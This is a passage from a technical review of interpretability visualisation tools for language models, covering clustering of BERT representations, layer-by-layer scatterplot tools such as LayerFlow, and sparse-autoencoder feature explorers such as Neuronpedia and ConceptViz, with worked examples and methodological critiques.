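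The human study compared this method with hierarchical clustering. Fourteen annotators looked at word clouds for 19 film-review sentences, without seeing the sentences. Each cloud showed the cluster containing the sentence's most influential word. The annotators guessed whether the model had classified each sentence as positive or negative.

| | Hierarchical clustering | Learned codebook |
|---|---|---|
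| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.864 |
| Guesses that matched the model | 54.1% | 78.2% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 5.98 | 8.44 |

The kappa of 0.864 is not comparable with the 0.61 of Dalvi and colleagues, because it measures agreement between annotators who were guessing a sentiment, while the 0.61 measures agreement about whether a cluster was meaningful. A coherent cluster of words for land animals would score badly on the sentiment test because it suggests neither sentiment.

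The clustering results also show that annotators can agree and still be wrong. They agreed with each other much more often than chance (kappa = 0.59), yet they matched the model only slightly more often than a coin toss would. The same word clouds must have misled many of them in the same way.

The study's effective sample is also smaller than 266 guesses per method, because the annotators mostly agreed and their guesses about the same sentence are nearly repeats of each other. The difference between 54% and 78% amounts to about five of the 19 sentences. The result is promising, but a different choice of sentences could change it considerably.

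In a separate test, the researchers checked whether the clusters matter for classification by removing the direction of a cluster's central vector from a sentence's representation and measuring how much a probe's accuracy fell. A larger drop meant the direction mattered more. Removing directions found by the codebook caused the largest drop in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and removing those found by hierarchical clustering did so in 3. This test shows more than a word cloud can, but it measures whether the probe uses the information, not whether the model does.

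Codebook size made little difference in this test. For one model on the film reviews, accuracy after removal was 7.7% with 50 entries and 6.1% with 400. But the researchers warn that with 50 entries, several concepts have to share an entry, which makes interpretation harder. Berger's 50 clusters probably have the same problem.

Yu and colleagues propose a simpler codebook that rebuilds vectors from the same layer. Its main advantage is that it uses less memory. With 500,000 vectors, it needed about 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for k-means, but took about two minutes longer. When they removed a cluster's direction, the codebook changed the model's confidence most in 6 of 9 cases. The gains were mainly in newer models that process text from left to right. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, k-means did slightly better on two of the three datasets.

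Three language models also ranked the clusters by how well they explained each classification. The codebook came first in 8 of 12 settings, and k-means in only one. No human annotators checked these rankings. On the current evidence, a codebook is worth the extra complexity for large datasets and newer models, but replacing k-means would probably improve Berger's display less than showing each cluster's words or loading more than one book.

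### Leaving some words out

K-means and the codebooks both put every word in a cluster, even if it fits nowhere. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) instead use a method that looks for dense groups of at least 50 vectors and leaves the rest unassigned. They applied it to 100,000 tokens in versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, after using UMAP to reduce each vector to 50 numbers.

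In the median case, only about 45% of tokens belonged to a group, and the share fell from about 65% in the early layers to about 40% in the later ones. Some of the remaining tokens may belong to groups with fewer than 50 members, and UMAP may have distorted others. Even so, if BERT is similar, many of the words in Berger's clusters are there only because k-means assigns every word to a cluster. This problem would be worst in the later layers, where context has the most influence and the clusters are potentially the most interesting.

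A language model labelled the groups, and the results differ from those of Dalvi and colleagues. In Llama, 45.7% of groups reflected meaning and 45.1% reflected grammar. In Qwen, 39.8% reflected meaning and 53.2% reflected grammar. Dalvi and colleagues had removed function words and told annotators to consider meaning first, so their long list of semantic labels probably understates how much of the grouping follows grammar. In both Llama and Qwen, groups that combined grammar and meaning became more common in the later layers.

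## How can a display follow words from layer to layer?

Berger's system shows one of BERT's 12 layers at a time. A user can load layer 3 and then layer 9, but nothing on the screen connects the two. Each layer has its own vectors and therefore its own clusters, so a cluster in layer 3 has no obvious counterpart in layer 9. Berger left a fuller comparison of layers to future work. An earlier display by Coenen and colleagues had the same limit, using UMAP to plot 1,000 occurrences of a chosen word in one layer. For "die", it showed three well-separated meanings.

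Researchers often want to know how a word's representation changes between layers. If the representations of the noun "handle" and the verb "handle" start close together and move apart in layer 4, the early layers must have used the surrounding words to separate them. A display can show this only if it follows each occurrence of a word through several layers.

### LMExplorer: a scatterplot for every layer

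*Explaining Contextualization in Language Models using Visual Analytics* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool called LMExplorer. It draws 12 scatterplots, one for each layer of BERT, from layer 1 at the top to layer 12 at the bottom. Each point stands for one occurrence of a word or, if the user prefers, the average of all its occurrences. Lines join each point to its position in the next layer.

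Ordinary UMAP can rotate or mirror the picture from one layer to the next even when every word keeps the same neighbours, which would send these lines across the screen and make them hard to read. LMExplorer therefore uses Aligned UMAP, which flattens layer 1, uses the result as an anchor for layer 2, and continues this way to layer 12. The anchoring also makes successive pictures more alike, so some of the continuity a user sees comes from the method and not from BERT.

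The colour of a point shows the word's self-similarity, which is Ethayarajh's measure of the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. Sevastjanova and colleagues examined 496 words from 800 sentences, mostly news. Names like "Israel" and words with a single meaning, like "rabies", had high self-similarity in every layer. Words with unrelated meanings, like "set", had low self-similarity, and prepositions did too from the middle layers onwards. These results matched the researchers' expectations from linguistic theory. But quantifiers such as "some" had mid-range values in every layer, while the modal verb "must" and the time adverb "yesterday" started higher and fell towards the middle. The researchers had expected low values for all three kinds of word. They conclude that BERT fails to capture words that are partly grammatical and partly meaningful.

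This conclusion is too strong because a word used in varied contexts doesn't necessarily need varied vectors. "Yesterday" means the day before today whatever the sentence is about, so a fairly stable vector could just as well be a sign that BERT represents the word correctly. The researchers also cite studies in which language models handled quantifiers and modal verbs badly. Those studies are better evidence of a weakness, though self-similarity can't show that the vectors cause the mistakes.

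### LMFingerprints: scoring what each layer adds

*LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022) summarises the layers with scores. For each occurrence of a word, the program finds the ten nearest vectors that belong to other words. Some scores measure how much the word's vector has changed, for example from its value before the first layer. Others measure what the word has in common with these neighbours, such as part of speech, spelling or position in the sentence.

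The tool draws a grid for each of six language models, with a row for each layer and a column for each score. Large yellow circles mark the layers where a score is highest, and large grey circles mark those where it is lowest. The circles show only how the layers rank on each score, so a large circle may reflect a tiny difference. The user has to click a column to see the actual values.

The grids and their companion charts show that context has little effect on the representations of numbers. Even in BERT's upper layers, the nearest neighbours of a year are other numbers. Context has a larger effect on stopwords, very common words like "a" that many programs discard. Their neighbours are other grammatical words in the lower layers, but often nouns and verbs from the same sentence in the upper layers.

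This is better evidence than Ethayarajh's sentence scores, which probably exaggerate how much words from one sentence resemble each other. It also suggests that the long phrases in Berger's span view depend partly on the choice of model. In "New York city", BERT's vector for "York" is close to those for "New" and "city", so k-means is more likely to put the whole name in one cluster. In GPT-2, "York" is closer to "Jersey", "Angeles" and "Francisco", which fill the same place in other names.

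### LayerFlow: bands between the layers

*LayerFlow* uses scatterplots and adds several ways to check them. The user picks a word such as "cell", and the tool collects its occurrences from 38,405 annotated English sentences. It reduces each layer to two dimensions with PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP and places the scatterplots side by side. It can also show two methods at once, one above the other. The examples have up to about 150 occurrences per layer, compared with at least 75,000 in Berger's system, so it is much better suited to studying one word than a whole book.

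Broad, partly transparent bands connect the scatterplots, as in a Sankey diagram, a chart that shows how quantities flow from one stage to the next. Word occurrences that stay in the same neighbourhood and share a property, such as part of speech, merge into one band. An occurrence that leaves its group stands out as a separate strand. Other programs assign the parts of speech and word senses, so their mistakes can look like BERT's.

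The bands follow clusters in the flattened pictures, so a band may split because the projection has separated a group that is still together in the full vectors. The tool also moves clusters up or down to stop the bands from overlapping, which further distorts the distances between clusters.

### Checking a picture against the full vectors

LayerFlow clusters each layer twice, once using the full 768-number vectors and once using the flattened points in the picture. It can outline the members of either kind of cluster. If the outline of a cluster from the full vectors fits closely around a group in the picture, that group probably exists in the full vectors too. If the outline covers several groups, the projection may have scattered a real cluster, although a single outlier can also stretch an outline.

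The program uses hierarchical clustering. For each layer, it picks the merging rule and number of clusters that give the best silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the clusters are. A change in the number of clusters between two layers may therefore come from a different merging rule.

A more serious problem is that LayerFlow uses cosine distance for the flattened points as well as for the full vectors. Cosine distance depends only on each point's direction from the origin, so the distance between (1, 1) and (5, 5) is zero. The origin of a UMAP picture has no meaning, yet shifting the whole picture could change the clusters. Ordinary straight-line distance would avoid this.

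Users can also view distance matrices, which are grids with a row and a column for every occurrence. Cells are dark blue for pairs that are close together and yellow for pairs that are far apart. The tool puts similar occurrences next to each other, so a real cluster appears as a dark block. Comparing the matrix for the full vectors with the one for the flattened points shows which blocks the projection has removed or added.

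The simplest check is to draw a line from each point to its nearest neighbour in the full vector space. Short lines within a group suggest that the picture has kept neighbours together, while many long lines between groups mean it has separated them.

### How certain is a cluster's label?

LayerFlow labels each cluster with the most common property of its members, such as "noun" or a phrase that they share. It gives each label a certainty:

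certainty = (cluster members with the label ÷ all occurrences with the label)² × (cluster members with the label ÷ cluster size)²

The first fraction is the share of the label's occurrences that are in the cluster, and the second is the share of the cluster's occurrences that have the label. Suppose a user loads 40 occurrences of "handle", 25 as a noun and 15 as a verb. Here are three clusters that the program might label "noun".

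| Possible cluster | Nouns | Size | Share of all nouns | Share of cluster | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly nouns | 18 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Small but pure | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Every occurrence | 25 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.39 |

The first cluster's certainty is 0.72² × 0.90², or about 0.42. The second contains only nouns, so its label is completely accurate, but its certainty is close to zero because most of the nouns are outside it. The third doesn't separate the words at all, yet its certainty is almost as high as the first's. The certainty is therefore not the probability that a label is right, and a low value can mean either a mixed cluster or a label spread over several clusters. Showing the two fractions separately would be clearer.

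### Measuring false and missing neighbours

Two further scores treat the clusters of the full vectors as correct and measure how well the picture preserves each point's neighbourhood. The program links all the points in the picture with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. It then starts at one point and repeatedly adds the nearest point along the tree, until it has added as many points as there are other members in the starting point's original cluster. In a faithful picture, the added points are those other members.

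false-positive rate = points reached from other clusters ÷ all points in other clusters

false-negative rate = fellow members not reached ÷ all fellow members

The example below uses the six occurrences of "handle" from the k-means table, with invented positions along a single line. The full vectors form a cluster of nouns (A) and a cluster of verbs (B), but the projection puts the occurrence that refers to a pan's handle too close to the verbs.

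| Occurrence | Position | Original cluster | Positions reached | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the door handle | 0 | A | 1, 5 | 0% | 0% |
| a broken handle | 1 | A | 0, 5 | 0% | 0% |
| the handle of the pan | 5 | A | 7, 8 | 67% | 100% |
| they handle complaints | 7 | B | 8, 9.5 | 0% | 0% |
| we can handle it | 8 | B | 7, 9.5 | 0% | 0% |
| please handle with care | 9.5 | B | 8, 7 | 0% | 0% |

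Each cluster has three members, so the program looks for two others each time. Starting from the pan's handle, it finds two of the three verbs, a rate of 2 ÷ 3, and misses both of the other nouns, a rate of 2 ÷ 2.

"They handle complaints" is at 7, and its two nearest points in a straight line are at 8 and 5. A simpler measure would therefore wrongly count the pan's handle, at 5, as a neighbour. The tree method avoids this error by going from 7 to 8 and then to 9.5, which is only 1.5 away from 8.

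The false-positive rate can be misleading when one cluster contains nearly everything, because a few misplaced points can give almost every point the worst possible rate. Suppose 95 of 100 occurrences are in one cluster and the other five are outliers. Starting from a member of the cluster, the program reaches 94 of the other 99 points. If the picture places the outliers in the middle of the cluster, the program will probably reach all five. The false-positive rate is then 5 ÷ 5, or 100%, while the false-negative rate is 5 ÷ 94, or about 5%.

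### What LayerFlow showed for four words

A computational linguist used LayerFlow to explore "cell", "strike" and "post". The occurrences of "cell" referred to phones, living cells, prison cells and political groups. PCA separated the phones from the other senses along the horizontal axis. In layers 2, 4 and 5, the vertical axis also separated living cells from prison cells. Aligned UMAP put all the senses except phones so close together that the clustering program merged them. This lowered the quality scores, although the senses still occupied different parts of the picture.

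The separation may depend as much on neighbouring words as on meaning. "Phone" often follows "cell" when "cell" means a phone, and "cell block" formed its own group in layers 4 and 5. A harder test would include sentences such as "my cell rang", where no neighbouring word names the device.

For "strike", PCA did much worse. Many of the lines between nearest neighbours ran from one group to another, showing that PCA had separated true neighbours. Aligned UMAP's three groups, one of them for hunger strikes, mostly kept neighbours together. But this test favours UMAP, which builds its picture from a network of nearest neighbours, as Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. Occurrences also moved between clusters more often with PCA, but that comparison is not fair either, because Aligned UMAP ties each layer to the one before.

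The results for "post" were harder to interpret. False-positive rates were high in the first nine layers, and false-negative rates rose in layers 6 to 9. In the early layers, the clustering of the full vectors had put nearly every occurrence in one cluster with a few outliers, while Aligned UMAP showed several groups. The false-positive rate is least reliable in this situation. The linguist suspected the clustering and checked the distance matrices, which were inconclusive. Many of the lines between nearest neighbours led to other groups, which confirmed that the picture was misleading.

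LayerFlow used "active" to check a known result. In BERT's middle layers, occurrences before a noun ("an active volcano") formed one group, and those after a linking verb ("the volcano is active") formed another. Only one or two occurrences were in a different group from their nearest neighbour, which makes this the most convincing of the four cases. Because "active" is an adjective in both positions, the split also supports the suspicion that Berger's cluster of words like "master" reflects position before a noun more than word class.

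### How far can a flat picture be trusted?

After reviewing 136 papers on visual analysis and the evidence on each method, Jeon and colleagues conclude that UMAP and t-SNE are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging the distance between clusters or how tightly packed a cluster is. A LayerFlow user can see from a UMAP picture that uses of "cell" in the prison sense form a group, but cannot conclude that this group is closer to the political sense than to the phone sense.

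In general, a flat display cannot keep even all the neighbours right. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) studied networks in which links join neighbouring points. A faithful picture has to keep linked points closer together than unlinked ones. They proved that for most possible networks, the number of dimensions this requires grows with the number of points. They cite an older result that nearly all networks of 37 or more points need at least one dimension for every 15 points. Nearly all networks of 150 points therefore need at least ten dimensions, while a page has two. Word vectors are more orderly than most possible networks, though. The proofs rule out a general guarantee but do not show how wrong any particular picture is.

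Rerunning UMAP can reveal unstable clusters, but a pattern that appears in every run may still be spurious. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports up to 1,000 runs on each of 31 datasets. For some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. For a random cloud of points with no clusters, every run produced almost the same picture, with the same spurious dense patches. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run, then taking each point's median position across runs, reduced this problem with little effect on overall quality. LayerFlow users could do the same for each layer.

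According to the same study, LayerFlow has two drawbacks. Its bands depend on the order of the scatterplots, and only a limited number of scatterplots fit across a page. The order is hardly a problem for layers, which have a natural order. The limited width is a bigger concern for models with many more layers than BERT.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) also applied PCA and UMAP to the layers of newer kinds of model, GPT-2 and LLaMa. After attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each word on its own. In the intermediate layers, the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward part occupied clearly separate regions.

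In *Semantic Pathway*, Singh and Mueller (2025) use t-SNE to draw the path of a single word through GPT-2. In one example, they compare the paths of the same "of" before two different continuations of a text, and the paths diverge. The projection is a more likely cause than the one they give, which is that GPT-2 recomputes its vectors as the text grows. GPT-2 works strictly from left to right, so later words cannot change the vectors of an earlier one. Singh and Mueller also warn that t-SNE may distort distances and that users should read the paths only qualitatively.

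### Counts or distances?

Berger's charts avoid these distortions because they count cluster labels instead of projecting the vectors. But the labels don't show how far apart occurrences are. Suppose two cluster centres lie at 2 and 8 on a line, so the boundary is at 5. Occurrences at 4.9 and 5.1 get different labels although they are almost identical, while those at 5.1 and 11 get the same label. A scatterplot would show these distances if the projection preserved them.

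Labels are safer for counting and comparing groups, while scatterplots are more useful for finding borderline cases, which the user can then check against the full vectors. A display could also follow words through the layers without projection, by clustering the full vectors in each layer and counting how many word occurrences move from each cluster to each cluster in the next layer. If 90 of the 100 occurrences in a layer 4 noun cluster were in the same cluster in layer 5, a broad band would connect the two clusters.

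This would add a comparison between layers, which Berger's system lacks, and it would work for thousands of occurrences. It would also be a small change for LayerFlow, which already clusters the full vectors but bases its bands on the flattened ones. The display could also show each occurrence's distance from its cluster centre to keep borderline cases visible.

### Turning hidden representations into words

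Another way to avoid flattening is to translate each hidden representation into a word. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, describe a tool that does this for models that predict the next token. It rescales a vector x, multiplies it by a table W with one column per token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

P(token) = softmax(x ÷ √(average of the squared numbers in x) × W)

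The tool shows a grid of the most probable tokens, with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. Early layers are easier to read with the model's input table and late layers with its output table, so by default the tool reads each layer with a mixture of the two, W. A quarter of the way up the layers, W is three-quarters input table and one-quarter output table.

Brunello and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral to reverse the number 13843234. It answered 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the last 3. The grid showed that the feed-forward part of a late layer had produced the correct 8, but the model still output a 3 in its place. When they inserted the vector for 8 at an earlier point, the model put both digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end.

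Inserting a vector tests whether the information in it affects the answer, which neither Berger's clusters nor LayerFlow's scatterplots can test. But InTraVisTo follows only one text at a time, so it cannot show that "handle" forms two groups across a book. A single token is also a poor summary of a vector that may contain grammar, position and meaning.

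## How do recent tools explore the learned features of large models?

A hidden representation can contain several kinds of information, but a cluster label or a single predicted token captures only one of them. A sparse autoencoder splits the representation into parts called features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. Recent displays let people search and map thousands of features, and some let them adjust a feature and see how the model's output changes.

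Each number in a hidden representation is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) connects this to superposition, the hypothesis that models often need to represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder therefore has many more features than the representation has numbers, but only a few are active for any one token.

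### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train the autoencoder on vectors from one layer and leave the language model itself unchanged. An encoder turns each vector into feature activations, and a decoder uses these to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(E × x + b)

x̂ = D × z + c

Here x is the hidden representation, z is the list of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of numbers that shift the results. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches most features off. Each feature's column in D is called its direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results.

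The invented example below uses four words from the sentence about Glasgow Cathedral. Each vector has two numbers. The autoencoder has four features, with directions (1, 0) for buildings, (0, 1) for names, (−1, 0) for actions and (0, −1) for articles. The encoder uses the same directions and subtracts 0.2 from each result. The value of c is zero.

| Token | Vector | Building | Name | Action | Article | Rebuilt vector |
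|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abbey | (2, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1.8, 0) |
| stands | (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | (−1.8, 0) |
| Glasgow | (0.1, 2) | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1.8) |
| Cathedral | (2, 1) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | (1.8, 0.8) |

For "Cathedral", the building feature gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and the name feature gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The other two results are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero.

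Training balances accuracy against the number of active features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give this formula for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models:

loss = squared error + λ × number of active features

If λ is 0.1, the loss for "Cathedral" is 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28. Switching off the name feature would raise it to 1.14, because the rebuilt vector would be much less accurate. For "abbey", switching on the name feature at 0.1 would reduce the error by only 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.1, so the feature should stay off.

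Some autoencoders fix the number of active features instead. Real autoencoders are also much larger. According to *DECODE*, they typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, with less than 1% active at a time.

### Several features instead of one cluster

K-means has to put "Cathedral" in one cluster. In the earlier example, it put the word in the cluster of names, so the clustering no longer showed its connection with "abbey". The autoencoder keeps both the connection with names and the connection with "abbey", and gives each a strength. An autoencoder restricted to one active feature per token would be close to k-means.

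Phrases built from features can overlap, unlike Berger's, where each word has only one label. In "Glasgow Cathedral", the name feature is active on both words and the building feature only on "Cathedral", so one phrase lies inside the other. The two features also occur together within a single token, and Berger's co-occurrence view cannot show such pairs because its smallest spacing is 1.

Autoencoders share some weaknesses with k-means, since the researcher still chooses the number of groups and the result still depends on the random starting point. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared features that reappear when training is repeated with features that do not. The stable features had better-scoring descriptions. Among well-scored descriptions, "substring" appeared in 38.9% for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.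 Features that respond to fragments of spelling are therefore less likely to reappear across training runs than features that respond to words in context. A display built on a single autoencoder cannot show which features are stable.

### What Neuronpedia offers

Most of the newer displays draw on Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the internals of language models. Johnny Lin started it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It was briefly a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that half of the roughly 10,000 explanations scored higher than GPT-4's.

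By late 2026 the site covered about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and held more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and other data. Users can search over 50 million features and other vectors by meaning, or enter text to see which features respond most strongly. They can also steer a model, trace its intermediate steps as a graph, and do all of this from their own programs. The site now covers more than autoencoders. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

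Neuronpedia gives each feature a page, called a dashboard, that shows the texts that activate the feature most, the output tokens it makes more likely, how often it is active, and the features with the most similar directions. One feature in layer 16 of a Gemma 3 model is described as "the concept of drift". Neuronpedia built that feature's dashboard from 238,145 chat texts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens.

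A language model wrote the description from a tiny part of that material. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* settings give the describing model 24 tokens around a feature's strongest activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a similar pipeline and adds five ways to score the results. Nobody could write millions of descriptions by hand, but the method favours whatever the most extreme examples have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that such examples can be misleading for BERT's neurons.

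The dashboards are good for checking a feature someone has already chosen, but *DECODE* argues that they offer little guidance on which of the thousands of features to open.

### ConceptViz: from a concept to a feature

In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that starts from a concept the user types in. It covers the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, with an autoencoder of 16,384 features for each layer. ConceptViz takes a description of each feature, written by GPT-4o-mini, from Neuronpedia. A text-embedding model converts each description and the user's query into vectors of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

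In the main example, a user types "plant" and GPT-4o suggests a clearer query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", which matches more descriptions.

To recommend a layer, the tool then searches all the layers for the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose descriptions best match the query. It ranks the layers on each of these three lists by how many features they contribute, and puts the layer with the best average rank first. The matches for "plant" were mostly in the early layers, and the user chose layer 4.

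A layer scores higher on this measure when it has more matching descriptions, so a layer with thirty narrow plant features will rank above one with a single excellent plant feature. The ranking is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but it is weak evidence of where the model represents the concept best.

The next view is a map of the layer's 16,384 features. UMAP reduces the description vectors to two dimensions, and hierarchical clustering divides them into 10, 30 or 90 groups, depending on the zoom level. Each group is labeled with the words most distinctive of its descriptions. A red pin marks the query, and blue points mark the matching features. The user zoomed from a scientific region to an environmental one and found feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

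### Checking the description against the text

For each feature, ConceptViz shows an activation-similarity matrix, which compares the feature's description with its behaviour on real text. The tool ranks sample texts by the feature's highest activation in each text and, separately, by each text's similarity to the description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. The invented texts below show the two ways they can differ.

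| Text | Activation (rank) | Similarity to description (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Water your plants weekly | 9.1 (1) | 0.66 (1) |
| The plant employs 400 workers | 8.0 (2) | 0.25 (4) |
| Plant the bulbs in autumn | 7.5 (3) | 0.58 (3) |
| Ferns and mosses thrive in shade | 0.9 (4) | 0.60 (2) |
| Share prices fell on Monday | 0.0 (5) | 0.05 (5) |

The text about the factory activates the feature strongly although the description does not cover it, while the text about ferns fits the description but hardly activates the feature. Both texts would stand out in the matrix because they lie away from the diagonal. Selecting a region of the matrix also updates a bar chart of the tokens that activated the feature. This is brushing, as in Berger's display.

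The user's matrix for feature 983 mostly followed the diagonal, but one point, from a text that used "plant" to mean a factory, had high activation and low similarity. The feature's top output tokens were forms of the same word, such as "plants" and "planted". Li and colleagues conclude that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant" while associating it with botany.

This usefully corrects the description, although the model's design may partly explain it. Gemma reads from left to right, and nothing before "plant" in "The plant employs 400 workers" shows which sense is meant. BERT reads the text on both sides of a word and could separate the senses, so Berger's membership view might show them as two clusters. A fairer test of feature 983 would use sentences in which the clue comes first, such as "The car company closed its plant".

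### Concept Explorer: a map with several levels

A map that shows every feature at once is crowded. Concept Explorer, the tool described in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026), instead arranges 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2 on several levels. For each feature, Marcílio-Jr and Eler collected the 16 texts that activated it most, had GPT5-mini write a description from them, and converted the description into a vector.

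A method called HUMAP builds the levels. It links each feature to the features with the most similar descriptions, then simulates many random walks along the links. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and only these appear on the next level up. The program measures two landmarks' similarity by how much their neighbourhoods overlap, and draws each level with UMAP. Each landmark stands for a group of features on the level below, and its circle is larger when the group is larger. The user can select a landmark and redraw only its group.

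One landmark, for symbols, represented 20 features. Redrawing them revealed separate groups for programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators. Elsewhere, a region for punctuation contained one feature for the ends of sentences and another for dashes and list markers. Most users would not think to search for a dash feature, so this browsing is an advantage over ConceptViz, which needs a starting query.

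Marcílio-Jr and Eler also want to find the rarest concepts. They look for points far from any dense group, landmarks with small groups, and unusual descriptions. All three signals come from the features' descriptions, and a feature with a rare description could still be active often. Finding rare features would require counting how often each one is active, which Neuronpedia's dashboards already do.

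### What a map of descriptions can hide

ConceptViz and Concept Explorer both place features on their maps according to how similarly another language model describes them. In LayerFlow, by contrast, the distances come from the vectors of the model being studied.

The English descriptions let a user search the map in ordinary language and give every region a readable name. They also make layers comparable. Feature 983 in layer 4 has no particular relation to feature 983 in layer 11, but both have English descriptions, so a user can search all 26 layers with one query.

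The drawback is that errors in the descriptions become part of the map. Concept Explorer seems to contain an example. Its prompt uses double angle brackets to mark the token that activated the feature, and several descriptions treat these brackets as part of the original text. Feature 9529, for instance, is described as responding to tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The same brackets appear in the group of placeholder markers that Marcílio-Jr and Eler present as a finding. At least part of that group probably reflects the prompt rather than something SmolLM2 learned.

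Vague descriptions cause a different problem. When Neuronpedia added a model trained only on Python code, its usual method produced labels like "snippets of code", which would have put many different units in the same spot on a map. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report that a prompt written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) mentions a test for vagueness that checks whether a description also fits unrelated features.

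Conversely, two features may have almost the same direction but land far apart because one description mentions grammar and the other a topic. A tidy map is also poor evidence that the features are meaningful, since any collection of sensible English phrases will form topics. Even features that responded at random would produce a tidy map if the describing model found a theme for each. Hussein and colleagues see a large programming region in their map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features and attribute it to the training data. The region would be firmer evidence if they had also counted how often those features are active.

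ConceptViz's activation-similarity matrix partly addresses this worry, because the activations come from the language model itself. The matrix revealed the factory sense of "plant", which the description had missed. But it shows only one feature at a time and does not move a badly described feature to a better place on the map. A search for plants would probably miss a plant feature described as "industrial terms", so the user would not open its matrix.

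The matrix also works best for features that represent topics, because it compares the description with the meaning of a whole text. A feature for dashes could look bad even with a perfect description, because sentences with dashes can be about anything. And because the matrix uses ranks, it spreads the texts out even when they all fit the description equally well.

*DECODE* tackles the descriptions more directly. Three language models describe each feature independently, and three measures score every description. Disagreement among them suggests a problem. An expert then sorts a small sample of features into five categories:

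- well explained
- descriptions that miss a shared spelling or word form
- descriptions that miss a shared topic or tone
- features with no coherent pattern
- pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily

A classifier learns from these judgements and labels the rest of the 16,384 features. Separating bad descriptions from bad features is useful because a bad description needs a new prompt, while a bad feature needs a new autoencoder. Agreement among three language models is only moderately reassuring, though, since they may share biases. *DECODE* acknowledges this, which is why it adds the scores and the expert.

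### SAE Semantic Explorer: a graph of overlapping neighbourhoods

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that selects features by their descriptions but arranges them by their own vectors. The tool starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, including food and mammals, or 1,683 academic subjects. For each concept, it retrieves the features whose descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept. The features come from Gemma-2-2b, with about 65,000 in each of its 26 layers.

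The tool draws the selected features with UMAP and also as a ball mapper graph, which does not depend on reducing the vectors' dimensions. To build the graph, the tool picks a feature and draws a ball of a fixed radius around it in the full space. It then does the same for a feature that no ball covers yet, and repeats this until every feature is covered. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share at least one feature.

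Suppose six features lie along a line: bread at 0, sugar at 2, honey at 3, bee at 4, wolf at 7 and fox at 8. The program processes them in that order, using a radius of 2.

| Ball centre | Range | Features in the ball | Joined to |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread (0) | −2 to 2 | bread, sugar | the honey ball, through sugar |
| honey (3) | 1 to 5 | sugar, honey, bee | the bread ball, through sugar |
| wolf (7) | 5 to 9 | wolf, fox | none |

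Yan and colleagues found a node containing "sugar", "honey" and "bee", which they describe as marking a boundary between food and animals. They also followed a path from computer science to mathematics. The two ends of a path need not be similar, because each step requires only a small overlap between connected nodes. For example, a path through "sugar" can connect "bread" and "bee", even though they are in different nodes.

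The radius strongly affects the graph. With a radius of 3, the balls would be centred on bread, bee and fox and would form one chain, connecting the wolf to the bread. The graph also depends on the starting point. With a radius of 2 and a start at sugar, the first ball would hold bread, sugar, honey and bee, and the graph would have two nodes and no lines. By default, the tool chooses a radius from the distances between features, then repeatedly multiplies it by 0.9 until no node has more than five features. A connection that appears at several radii is much better evidence than one that appears only at the default setting.

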